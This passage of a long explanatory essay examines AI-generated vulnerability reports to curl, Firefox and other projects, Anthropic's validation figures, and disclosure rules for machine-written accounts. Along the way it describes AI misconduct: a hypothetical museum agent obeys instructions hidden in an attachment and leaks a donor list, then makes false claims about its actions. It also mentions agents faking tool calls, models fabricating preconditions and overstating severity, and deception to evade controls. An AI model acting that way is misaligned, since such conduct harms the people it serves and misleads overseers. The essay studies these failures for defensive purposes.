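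Stenberg blamed people who submitted AI-generated reports with little effort or checking. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that these reports were exhausting the team. He tried banning the submitters, but they could open new accounts. The Linux news site LWN reported that public shaming helped, but not enough. The rewards ended on January 31, 2026, and a few days later he thought the early data suggested that ending them might make little difference.

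The reports then improved quickly. By April, slop was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, and more of the remaining reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. curl was receiving reports about twice as often as in 2025, when the frequency had already more than doubled from earlier years.

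Handling reports can still take much more work even after the share that are confirmed has recovered. The table below assumes 100 reports in 2024, a made-up number, and applies rounded versions of Stenberg's figures.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed rate | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Same length of time at the spring 2026 pace | 400 | 15% | 60 | 340 |

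At the 2026 pace, curl's maintainers learn of four times as many vulnerabilities as in 2024, but they also have to read four times as many reports that don't describe a vulnerability. Those reports are harder to dismiss than slop because they are long and detailed and often describe a real bug. According to Stenberg's weekly email of April 11, 2026, curl received seven reports that week and confirmed one. Many recent reports had turned out to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

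The confirmed rate was above 15% before the flood of AI reports and is about the same now. This doesn't show that AI has caught up with people, because curl no longer has a group of human-written reports for comparison. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months and that every one had involved AI to some extent. He usually infers this from the wording and length, because reporters rarely say which tools they used. These reports also reflect very different ways of working, from a researcher who investigates a model's suggestion for days to someone who pastes its output into a form.

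Several other things changed at about the same time. The end of the rewards may have driven away people who hoped for easy money. curl moved its reporting to GitHub and then back to HackerOne. The models improved, and earlier AI tools had already helped remove many of the easier bugs. The confirmed rate also depends on how the maintainers distinguish a bug from a vulnerability. Stenberg has since said he intends to reject more reports of flaws that would not hurt any real user, which would lower the rate even if the reports stayed the same.

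To compare people with models fairly, researchers would need to give the same code to people working alone, people using AI, and models working alone. Maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing who wrote them. curl's figures describe only the reports that people chose to send.

When Stenberg ran what he called an unscientific poll on the social network Mastodon, people from other projects, including Firefox, Python, git and the Linux kernel, said that they too were receiving more and better reports.

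### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. The company gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing. Stenberg was offered access too, but after weeks of delay he accepted a report that someone else had produced with the model.

The Mythos report on curl covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team spent several hours checking them (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). One was a real vulnerability of low severity, and one was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings they reported.

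According to a note in the report, the analysis used subagents to read the files and then rechecked every candidate against the source code before recording it. This second check evidently did not settle whether curl had documented the behaviour as a known limitation. A second check may repeat the first mistake, as can happen when a model misremembers a date.

The rest of the report was more accurate. It described about twenty bugs that the model had concluded were not vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. It also described the most heavily tested parts of curl as unlikely to contain flaws and listed none there.

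Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools, mostly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to the publication of a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools had the advantage of scanning curl first. He also considered AI tools in general much better at finding flaws than older code analysers. One scan of an unusually well-tested program is weak evidence of how Mythos compares with other models.

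A more impressive result came in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher used the company's new OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the curl team confirmed it within hours and rated it high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg called both the report and its reproducer "awesome".

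Most findings in curl are less serious. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week examining the code in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues of varying severity, and Stenberg reported in his weekly email of June 12, 2026 that the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

### Anthropic's validation figures

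Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
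| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. Anthropic calls this the "true positive rate", but that term usually means the share of real flaws that a test detects. The 94.2% figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

The figure also depends on which candidates the firms reviewed, and they had reviewed only about 17% of them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates. It has made the program crash for 400 of them, and 95% of these are real. The other 600 come from reading the code, and 30% of these are real. Reviewers who check only the crashes will report that 95% of the findings are valid, but the rate across all 1,000 is 56% (380 + 180 = 560).

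Anthropic asks the firms to prioritize critical and high-severity findings. This may not inflate the rate, because a model that exaggerates could rank its false alarms near the top. But the dashboard does not show how the reviewed candidates differ from the 31,590 not reviewed. If half of those were real, the rate for all candidates would be about 57%.

The definition of a valid finding is also generous. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate includes duplicates of earlier reports and findings that maintainers won't fix, so a flaw may count as valid even if it lies outside the threats the software is meant to resist. Anthropic uses the firms' judgments because maintainers can assess a flaw only after receiving the report. It warns that the firms may sometimes be wrong, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure.

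The 94.2% also doesn't describe what maintainers typically receive, because Anthropic sent 63% of its reports directly, without the security firms' review. In some cases it did so because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. For the rest, a firm reproduced the flaw, reassessed its severity and wrote the report. Because people checked and wrote those reports, their quality is weak evidence of how well a model writes reports by itself.

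Only 12% of the reported flaws had been patched by November, but the rest may still be real, because fixes take time and maintainers have many reports to deal with. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, was more sceptical of the validation rate. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Anthropic's public ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. He also noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed many more patches than the ledger. The withdrawals are weaker evidence of false alarms than they seem, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the entry's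 details creates a new one.

Duplicates are a clearer problem. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because it discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made. The firms' review can count a duplicate as valid, but the maintainer still has to read it and recognise that it describes a known flaw.

### Firefox and other partners

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had an encouraging experience with flaws found by AI. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 files over two weeks. The model reported its first serious memory flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, then reported it to Mozilla with a proposed patch written by Claude. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed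 the browser.

Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and the work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

There were only about a fifth as many vulnerabilities as reports, but the other reports were not necessarily mistakes, since Mozilla had asked for reports of crashes whose importance was uncertain. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results, but Mozilla's fixes are independent evidence that it considered the flaws real.

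The most direct comparison with people comes from Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives neither rate, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was. They also can't tell whether the people and the model searched the same code.

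Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that when Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used several leading models to search its own products for vulnerabilities, about 30% of the findings were false positives. That share fell as the company gave the models more information about the software.

These results seem to conflict, but the people judging the findings were often asking different questions.

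| Findings | Who judged them | What counted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's reviewed candidates | Firms working with Anthropic | Any valid finding, including duplicates and "won't fix" | 94.2% |
| AI findings in Palo Alto Networks' products | The company | Anything except a false positive | About 70% |
| Opus 4.6 reports on Firefox | Mozilla | A vulnerability | About 20% (22 from 112 reports) |
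| Mythos report on curl | curl's team | A vulnerability | 20% (1 of 5) |
| All reports to curl, spring 2026 | curl's team | A vulnerability | 15–16% |

Counting ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities would have given Firefox a far higher share. The 22 vulnerabilities made up only about a fifth of the reports, but Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in Firefox 148 and planned to fix the rest later. For the Mythos report on curl, the share would have risen only from one claim in five to two, because the other three claims described behaviour that curl had already documented.

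### Preconditions

A report can make an ordinary bug look like a vulnerability by assuming that something else has already gone wrong. The developer defnull calls these assumptions "fabricated conditions" in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. One report defnull received warned that an attacker who had obtained a server's secret signing key could do great damage. This is true, but the real security failure would be the theft of the key, which the software under examination had not caused. Another report demonstrated an error by calling an internal function directly, bypassing the checks that normally protect it.

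In defnull's experience, models do this most often when someone asks them to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is similar to how the agents invented an answer when they could not open a file. The honest answer would be that they found nothing, but the request seems to call for a finding. The post gives examples rather than counts, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether people do it less often.

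Stenberg describes a related pattern at curl, where AI models try strange combinations of options until something unexpected happens, then report the result as a vulnerability. Often nobody would use such a combination, or the fault would appear every time, so any developer who tried it would notice immediately. These reports may be wrong about the risk even when they describe the software's behaviour correctly.

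Disagreements over preconditions can take up a lot of time. In December 2025, curl fixed a reported bug but declined to class it as a vulnerability because it depended on a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before it agreed with curl in June 2026. Stenberg doesn't say whether the reporter had used AI, and a determined person could have pursued the same claim without it.

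### Severity

Anthropic's figures provide the best evidence that models exaggerate severity. By May 2026, security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical:

| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but not confirmed at that severity | 493 | 28.1% |
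| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Mythos was about three times as likely to overstate the severity of a real flaw as to report an invalid one. The 90.6% validity rate does not reflect these overstatements, which made up most of the model's errors.

Maintainers disagreed with the models even more. Around September, Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The sample was not representative, since Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious and many maintainers had not published a rating. But that prioritization can't explain why Claude and the maintainers rated the same flaws differently.

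It is harder to say why the ratings differ. Garrity suspects that Anthropic asked for severity ratings with a generic prompt, and that a specialist's instructions would produce better ones. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), he had already complained that the ledger omitted the factors behind each score, such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether Claude misunderstood the software or used a stricter scale.

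The security company XBOW found a similar weakness in Mythos. According to Axios, the company judged the model worse at validating exploits than at other work, and said that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

People overstate severity too. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. A reporter may want recognition or a reward, and usually knows less than the maintainers about how people use the software. Stenberg considers AI bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at rating severity, but says human reporters have the same trouble. None of these sources measures how much people exaggerate the same flaws, so it is unclear whether the models are worse.

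### Code that is already fixed

A report can also describe a flaw that no longer exists. Garrity found 18 published findings in Anthropic's ledger whose flaws maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This probably reflects delay more than inaccuracy, because a model may have found a real flaw that someone else fixed while the finding was waiting for review. The same could happen to a human researcher who waited as long.

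Some models have the more basic problem that they can't tell repaired code from vulnerable code. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Mythos had found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and AISLE's researchers gave the relevant code, with some context, to eight other models. All eight recognised the flaw.

The researchers then repaired the code and gave each model three attempts to recognise that it was safe. Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that only GPT-OSS-120B succeeded every time. Qwen3 32B succeeded twice, Codestral 2508 succeeded once, and the other five models failed all three attempts. In total, the models were right in 6 of 24 attempts, compared with about 12 expected from random guessing.

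A model that labeled all code vulnerable would have scored perfectly on the first test, so the eight correct detections are much less impressive than they seem.

In a separate test, AISLE gave more than 25 models a piece of code that looked dangerous but was safe. GPT-5.4 and every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got it right, as did some much smaller models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The newer Anthropic models may have improved, but one piece of code isn't enough to tell how much.

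AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that finding flaws doesn't require Mythos. It also tested the models on isolated pieces of code, whereas a complete system can run a reproducer against the latest version to check whether the flaw still appears. This is one reason maintainers value reproducers highly.

### Reproducers, explanations and fixes

AI has most clearly improved the reproducers in vulnerability reports. Stenberg says that writing one used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work but now takes "just a prompt or two", and that AI-assisted reports often include good ones. Mozilla's team said that minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the flaw and proposed patches helped it trust Anthropic's reports. All three let a maintainer check the claim without relying on the model's confidence.

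Models are also good at explaining individual flaws. Stenberg credits AI tools with noticing when code doesn't match the comment beside it or contradicts the technical standard it is supposed to follow. They can also examine code for systems on which the curl team can't run its other tools. By May 2026, he had seen AI report new examples of familiar types of vulnerability, but no new types.

However, the explanations are usually far too long. Stenberg says every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself several times. Maintainers have to find the central claim before they can test it, and a long report on an ordinary bug may take as much reading as one on a serious vulnerability. Stenberg prefers reports that open with a brief introduction written by a person, partly because it shows that someone other than the model has understood the problem.

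Even an incomplete fix can save time. Stenberg says that AI-written patches usually don't fix the problem completely, but he still wants reporters to include them because a patch that is 80% right helps maintainers understand the flaw. Patches from people often need revision too, since an outside researcher rarely knows the software's whole design.

A patch may appear to work but break the software in another way. If the model's patch for the museum's image library rejected every photograph above a certain size, the damaged file would no longer crash the program, but many good photographs would no longer open. Ben Asher and colleagues therefore recommend checking both that the flaw is gone and that the software still does its job. Their tools tried to trigger the original bug again and ran the project's ordinary tests, which gave the model feedback as it worked. The researchers don't guarantee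 that a patch that passes both checks is good enough to use, and they advise maintainers to review it as carefully as one from any other outside contributor.

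## How should disclosure rules treat an account written by a machine?

Suppose one volunteer maintains the image library behind the museum's website, and on Monday morning she finds 20 new vulnerability reports. Someone spent an hour having a model search the code and sent her everything it wrote. Each report takes her about three hours to check, so checking them all will take about 60 hours. If every report came with a working reproducer that she could run in 15 minutes, she would need only five hours to find out which ones described real faults.

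In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainer time to fix it before publication. A deadline, commonly 90 days, keeps a maintainer from leaving users uninformed indefinitely by doing nothing. The practice developed when most researchers spent days on a finding before reporting it, and that effort discouraged careless reports.

According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), two other assumptions behind the system no longer hold: that fixes would arrive at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Models can now help write fixes, and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

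Stenberg does not want curl to refuse reports because they were written with AI, since a real flaw endangers users whoever found it. There is also a practical obstacle. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the international catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so if curl declines to list a real one, someone else will. Most of the new rules therefore try to make the sender do more of the checking or spread it among more people.

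### Five sets of rules

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) cover what AI companies send to others. The other three policies compared here cover what recipients accept: curl's disclosure policy, HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* and the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a guide for people reporting flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel rules below come from a September 2026 development version of that guide.

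| | Who must check the finding | Evidence | Must the sender declare AI use? | Volume | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Generally a human security researcher | A confirmed finding, with a proposed patch where possible | Yes, Anthropic labels such reports | Agrees a pace before sending many findings to one project | Publishes after 90 days; from January 1, 2027, after 30 or 45 |
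| OpenAI | A security engineer | Usually the impact, affected versions and steps to reproduce | No, but it may credit an agent | No limit stated | No fixed date |
| curl | Its own security team | A brief explanation in the reporter's own words | No | Minor reports go to a public tracker | No fixed date; the fix usually comes with the next release |
| Linux kernel | The reporter, who must test the reproducer | Version, description, reproducer and conditions | No explicit duty | May ignore reports that don't meet the rules | Can hold back a finished fix for 7 days, exceptionally 14 |
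| HackerOne | A human expert, before submission | A reproducible demonstration of real impact | No | Penalties for mass low-quality reports | Publication needs the affected organisation's approval |

### Who does the checking

HackerOne has the strictest wording. Its users may run "hackbots", automated tools that look for flaws, but a person has to investigate and confirm each finding before submitting it. Anyone who submits unverified reports on a large scale gets a final warning for the first offence, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third. Repeatedly exaggerating severity also breaks its rules. Under GitHub's *Raising the bar*, human researchers are similarly accountable for the accuracy of their reports, whatever tools they use.

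The kernel's guide tells reporters to have their AI assistant read the rules, then lists what the assistant "MUST" do, including writing a plain-text report with the required evidence. But the person has to send the report, answer questions and run further tests. The developers may abandon a report if its sender can't discuss it.

OpenAI has an engineer review every flaw before a maintainer sees it, whether another engineer or an automated system found it. At least two people have therefore examined an engineer's finding by then, but perhaps only one has examined a machine's. A stricter policy might require more people to examine the machine's finding than the engineer's, because no person did the work behind the machine's account.

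Human review also takes time. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human checking remained its bottleneck, so it offered projects a faster route. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, projects that enrol receive findings directly from its models, with no human review. The service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

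curl enrolled, and on November 5 it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Its own policy says it can't handle reports sent by email, so Stenberg had to file each finding on the project's public tracker, partly by hand. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the other four were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed change would have created the flaw it warned about.

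A human reviewer at Anthropic might have caught that last one, but in most cases would have corrected a label rather than removed something made up. curl's maintainers did the reviewing instead. Unlike the image library's volunteer, they had agreed to do it, and they can also stop. Stenberg said it would be reasonable to reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial.

Recipients are also automating how they handle reports. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It now requires proof of identity from anyone submitting to a programme that pays rewards. Its agents process nearly half of all reports, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates. An agent can therefore reject a machine-written report before any person has read it. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts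 on these simpler decisions, though his post gives no error rates. If the researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews it.

### Should reporters have to say they used AI?

In May 2025 curl began asking everyone who submitted a report on HackerOne whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. The announcement, which Willison (2025) quoted, warned that anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove that a person was behind the report. Two months later Willison (2025) quoted a more detailed rule from Django, a toolkit for building websites. It required reporters to name the AI tools they had used, explain how they had used them and verify that the flaw was real.

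curl's current policy doesn't ask. It tells reporters to write in their "own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. By October, every recent report to curl had involved AI, according to Stenberg, so a "yes" would have told the maintainers nothing, and they could not have verified a "no".

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to tag code written with AI help, and only a person can certify the contribution and take responsibility for it. But someone who sends only a bug description, without a fix, has no explicit duty to disclose that AI wrote it.

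*The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, a blog post from the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, argues that maintainers need much more than the finished report, because it is only the agent's summary and can leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. The post recommends also giving them the prompt, the model's name, the exact version of the code, the tools the agent could use, the number of attempts and a statement of whether anyone independently verified the result.

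How much a report should be trusted depends partly on how many attempts were made. Suppose an agent examining sound code produces a convincing false alarm in one run out of 100. Someone who runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one, and can send only that one to the maintainer, who won't know about the other 299 runs.

A working reproducer would expose most such false alarms without any of this information. A prompt is a poor substitute because the same model can answer differently the next time, and even a careful prompt can produce a false finding. In its post, the Eclipse Foundation also says that maintainers still need steps to reproduce the flaw. The history of a finding is most useful for deciding which report to check first, or for judging a claim that is hard to test.

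### Deadlines when others may find the same flaw

From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish details of high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, and of all others after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The current limit for both is 90 days. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch, instead of 45, before giving full technical details. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target remains seven days.

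How much hurrying helps depends on how quickly other people find the same flaws. If someone else has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on any given day, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, over 90 days and 74% over 30 days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, those figures are 91% and 97%, so hurrying helps much less.

A short deadline can also do harm, because a flaw may be published before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and more time for systems that are hard to update. In practice, it has been more lenient than its policy. When it announced the change, it was still holding back some serious flaws whose 90 days had passed, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

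The kernel developers have gone much further. Their guide tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public from the start, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". It still asks reporters to withhold the reproducer and send it privately if a maintainer requests it. The guide bases this rule on the security team's experience and gives no figures. The rule also gives reporters who want to keep a bug secret a reason to hide their use of AI.

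curl decides by severity instead. In late October it was getting about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public tracker and to keep only the more serious ones private. Stenberg expects no less work per report but hopes that more people will share it. He acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

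Disclosure rules can conflict. If Claude finds a flaw in the kernel, Anthropic's policy calls for a private report, but the kernel's guide says to treat the bug as public. OpenAI avoids public trackers by default but says it will generally follow the recipient's procedure. Letting the recipient decide seems sensible, since the maintainers have to handle the report and know best how many people can help.

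### When the flaw is in the AI system

These rules were written mainly for flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's policy, for example, covers what Claude finds in other people's programs, and a separate policy covers reports about Anthropic's own systems. But a fault in a model may appear in only three runs out of 100, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence of how common it is. Models from several companies may share the fault, and there may be no single line of code to repair.

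Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) addressed these problems by proposing a standard "flaw report" that outside researchers and users could send to the developers of general-purpose AI systems. The report would identify the system, version, session and time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which policy or expectation the behaviour violated. It would also cover the flaw's severity, how often it occurs and who it could affect. For a harm that might recur, the reporter would supply examples and a statistical argument, so that the developer would not have to rely on one striking transcript.

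They also proposed that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws and legally protect researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw. The form has no separate field for the system's own explanation. A reporter could include one in the transcript, but would still have to describe and demonstrate the flaw.

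Governments have begun to require reports from developers. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The developer of a high-risk system must tell national authorities about serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but ten for a death and two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause.

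The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a report should contain the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that contributed.

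California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires companies that train the largest models to report only "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The company has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

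Neither law calls for the AI system's own account or specifies how much weight to give one. A company may still have to report a false account. If a hospital shut down a working backup because an agent had falsely claimed to have tested its replacement, that claim would be among the outputs the developer should describe under the EU code. An explanation the agent gave the next day would not be, because it could not have contributed to the incident. SB 53 also counts a model's deception of its own developer as an incident in itself if the model did it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

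Most failures, including all those at the museum so far, fall well below these thresholds. Customers and journalists often have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them about these failures and what the chatbot says.

### Whose admission is it?

In late December 2025 Grok produced a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Reuters, CNBC and other outlets then reported that Grok had apologised and was fixing the failure. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* objects that Grok had done neither. It had written "a heartfelt apology note" because a user told it to. When another user asked for a "defiant non-apology", Grok wrote one that told anyone who was upset to log off.

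Nobody at xAI had written or approved either the apology or the defiant version, so neither was the company's position. The apology also said that xAI was reviewing the incident, but Techdirt found no evidence that the company thought anything had failed. Days later, Grok was still producing similar images of women, and *Wired* counted at least 90 in under five minutes. A reader who believed the apology would have thought xAI was dealing with the problem, even though it was continuing in public.

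The same reasoning should apply to a chatbot's denials and excuses. If Grok had insisted that its safeguards worked, that would not have been a denial by xAI. A company also cannot excuse itself by pointing to a chatbot's remorse. Brinsa argues in *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* that even if a company had duties towards an AI, it would still have duties to its customers. However convincing the apology, an incident review still has to establish what failed and whether the correction works.

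Techdirt goes too far, though, if it means that investigators should ignore such texts. Grok's apology gave a date and described an image, and anyone could compare both with its public posts. The PocketOS confession likewise named rules and missing checks that an investigator could look up. Such details can help investigators decide which records to check, even when the account is worthless as an admission by the company.

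How disclosure rules should treat a machine-written account depends on the kind of claim it makes. Only someone authorised to speak for the company can state what it believes, regrets or plans. Claims about what the system did may be right or wrong, and there may be a log that settles the matter.

### Three ways to treat the same account

Suppose the museum has an agent that answers letters from the public, and it emails a list of 300 donors to a stranger. When a curator asks what happened, the agent makes four claims. Staff then investigate each claim, using an invented donor list for their tests.

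| The agent's claim | What the staff find |
|---|---|
| It sent the list at 2:10 p.m. | The mail server's log shows the message |
| It was following an instruction hidden in an attachment | The hidden text exists; the agent sends the test list in 7 of 10 runs with it and 0 of 10 without it |
| It had sent the list to someone else the week before | The log shows no such message |
| The developer has already fixed the problem | The developer had not heard of it |

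One position is that only the evidence should count. The museum would send the developer the log, the attachment and the test results, and it wouldn't matter whether a person or a machine had written the description. This gives the right answer on all four claims. It is also fair to reporters, since a flaw is real whether or not a model found it. It works particularly well for software flaws, because a maintainer can run the reproducer.

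But a rule that only evidence counts does not settle who has to collect it. Somebody had to think of running the agent with and without the hidden text, and then do it 20 times. If the museum had sent only the agent's account, the developer would have had to do that work. A developer that received such accounts from 5,000 customers would be in much the same position as the image library's volunteer.

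Requiring a named person to vouch for a machine-written report makes someone accountable for it. If a museum's head of IT has to sign the report, for example, she has a reason to check the log first, and the developer knows whom to call. HackerOne and the Linux kernel project both rely on this, and incident laws do something similar by placing the duty to report on a company.

Her signature supports only the parts of the account she has checked. She can vouch for the email and the test results, but she has no special insight into the agent's reasons. If she signs the whole account without reading it closely, she makes two false claims look more reliable. To be useful, the signature would need to come with a note of what she had checked and how. Requiring a signature could also stop a true report from being sent, since a small museum may have nobody who feels qualified to sign.

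The remaining position treats everything the agent wrote as a lead that logs or tests must confirm. The lead about the attachment was valuable because a person reading the document would not have seen the hidden text, and the staff might otherwise have blamed the email on a random error. The claim about the previous week was false, but disproving it took only a search of the log.

Leads can also narrow an investigation too much. The museum had given the agent access to the donor list even though it also read strangers' letters. This was arguably the more important cause, but the agent didn't mention it, so staff who checked only its four claims would have missed it. Staff also need to check those claims against logs that the agent can't alter, because some agents have faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

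For reports on other people's software, the first two positions together are enough. The reproducer shows whether the fault exists, and a named person has to run it before a maintainer spends time on the report. Apart from the length of the text, it makes little difference that a machine wrote it.

Disclosure rules should treat an agent's account of its own failure as a lead. These accounts mix accurate retelling with guesses, as in the donor case, so discarding them would lose accurate information. A person still has to check the account, and the finding should include only what the evidence supports.

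The positions differ most over claims that nobody can check. Suppose the agent adds that it had "hesitated" before sending the list. Someone who counts only evidence would leave this out, and the head of IT could not honestly vouch for it. An investigator following leads could record it as unconfirmed, which takes little effort and might be useful if agents elsewhere reported the same thing before similar failures. But others may drop the word "unconfirmed" when they repeat the claim, much as headlines left out the prompt behind Grok's apology.

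### Keeping a described weakness private

The museum now has a fairly accurate description of how a stranger could get private files from its agent. Before it tells anyone other than the developer, it has to consider that attackers could use the description too, as Zeng and colleagues warned. The risk may last longer than with ordinary software, where a maintainer can often fix a vulnerability by changing a few lines of code. The developer may have to retrain the model, which takes time and may only make the failure rarer, while every other customer keeps using the same model. Other companies' models may have the same weakness.

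The description might also be false, as two of the agent's four claims were. A false description is less dangerous to publish, but nobody knows whether it is false until someone tests it, so it makes sense to keep the details private until then. The transcript needs protection either way because it contains the donors' names.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other museums could protect themselves at once by taking away their agents' access to private files, but only if they know about the problem. A company may also prefer silence because the flaw is embarrassing. If attackers are likely to find the weakness soon anyway, each week of secrecy protects users less.

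The kernel's treatment of AI-found bugs suggests a compromise in which the museum announces the problem but holds back the reproducer. The museum could say publicly that documents from strangers can mislead agents of this kind, and advise others to limit what those agents can open. It would send the hidden text and the test results only to the developer, or to a coordination centre of the sort Longpre and colleagues proposed, which could alert other companies. It would also need to set a date for publishing more, so that the developer couldn't wait indefinitely. The policies compared above set no such date for a weakness in a model.

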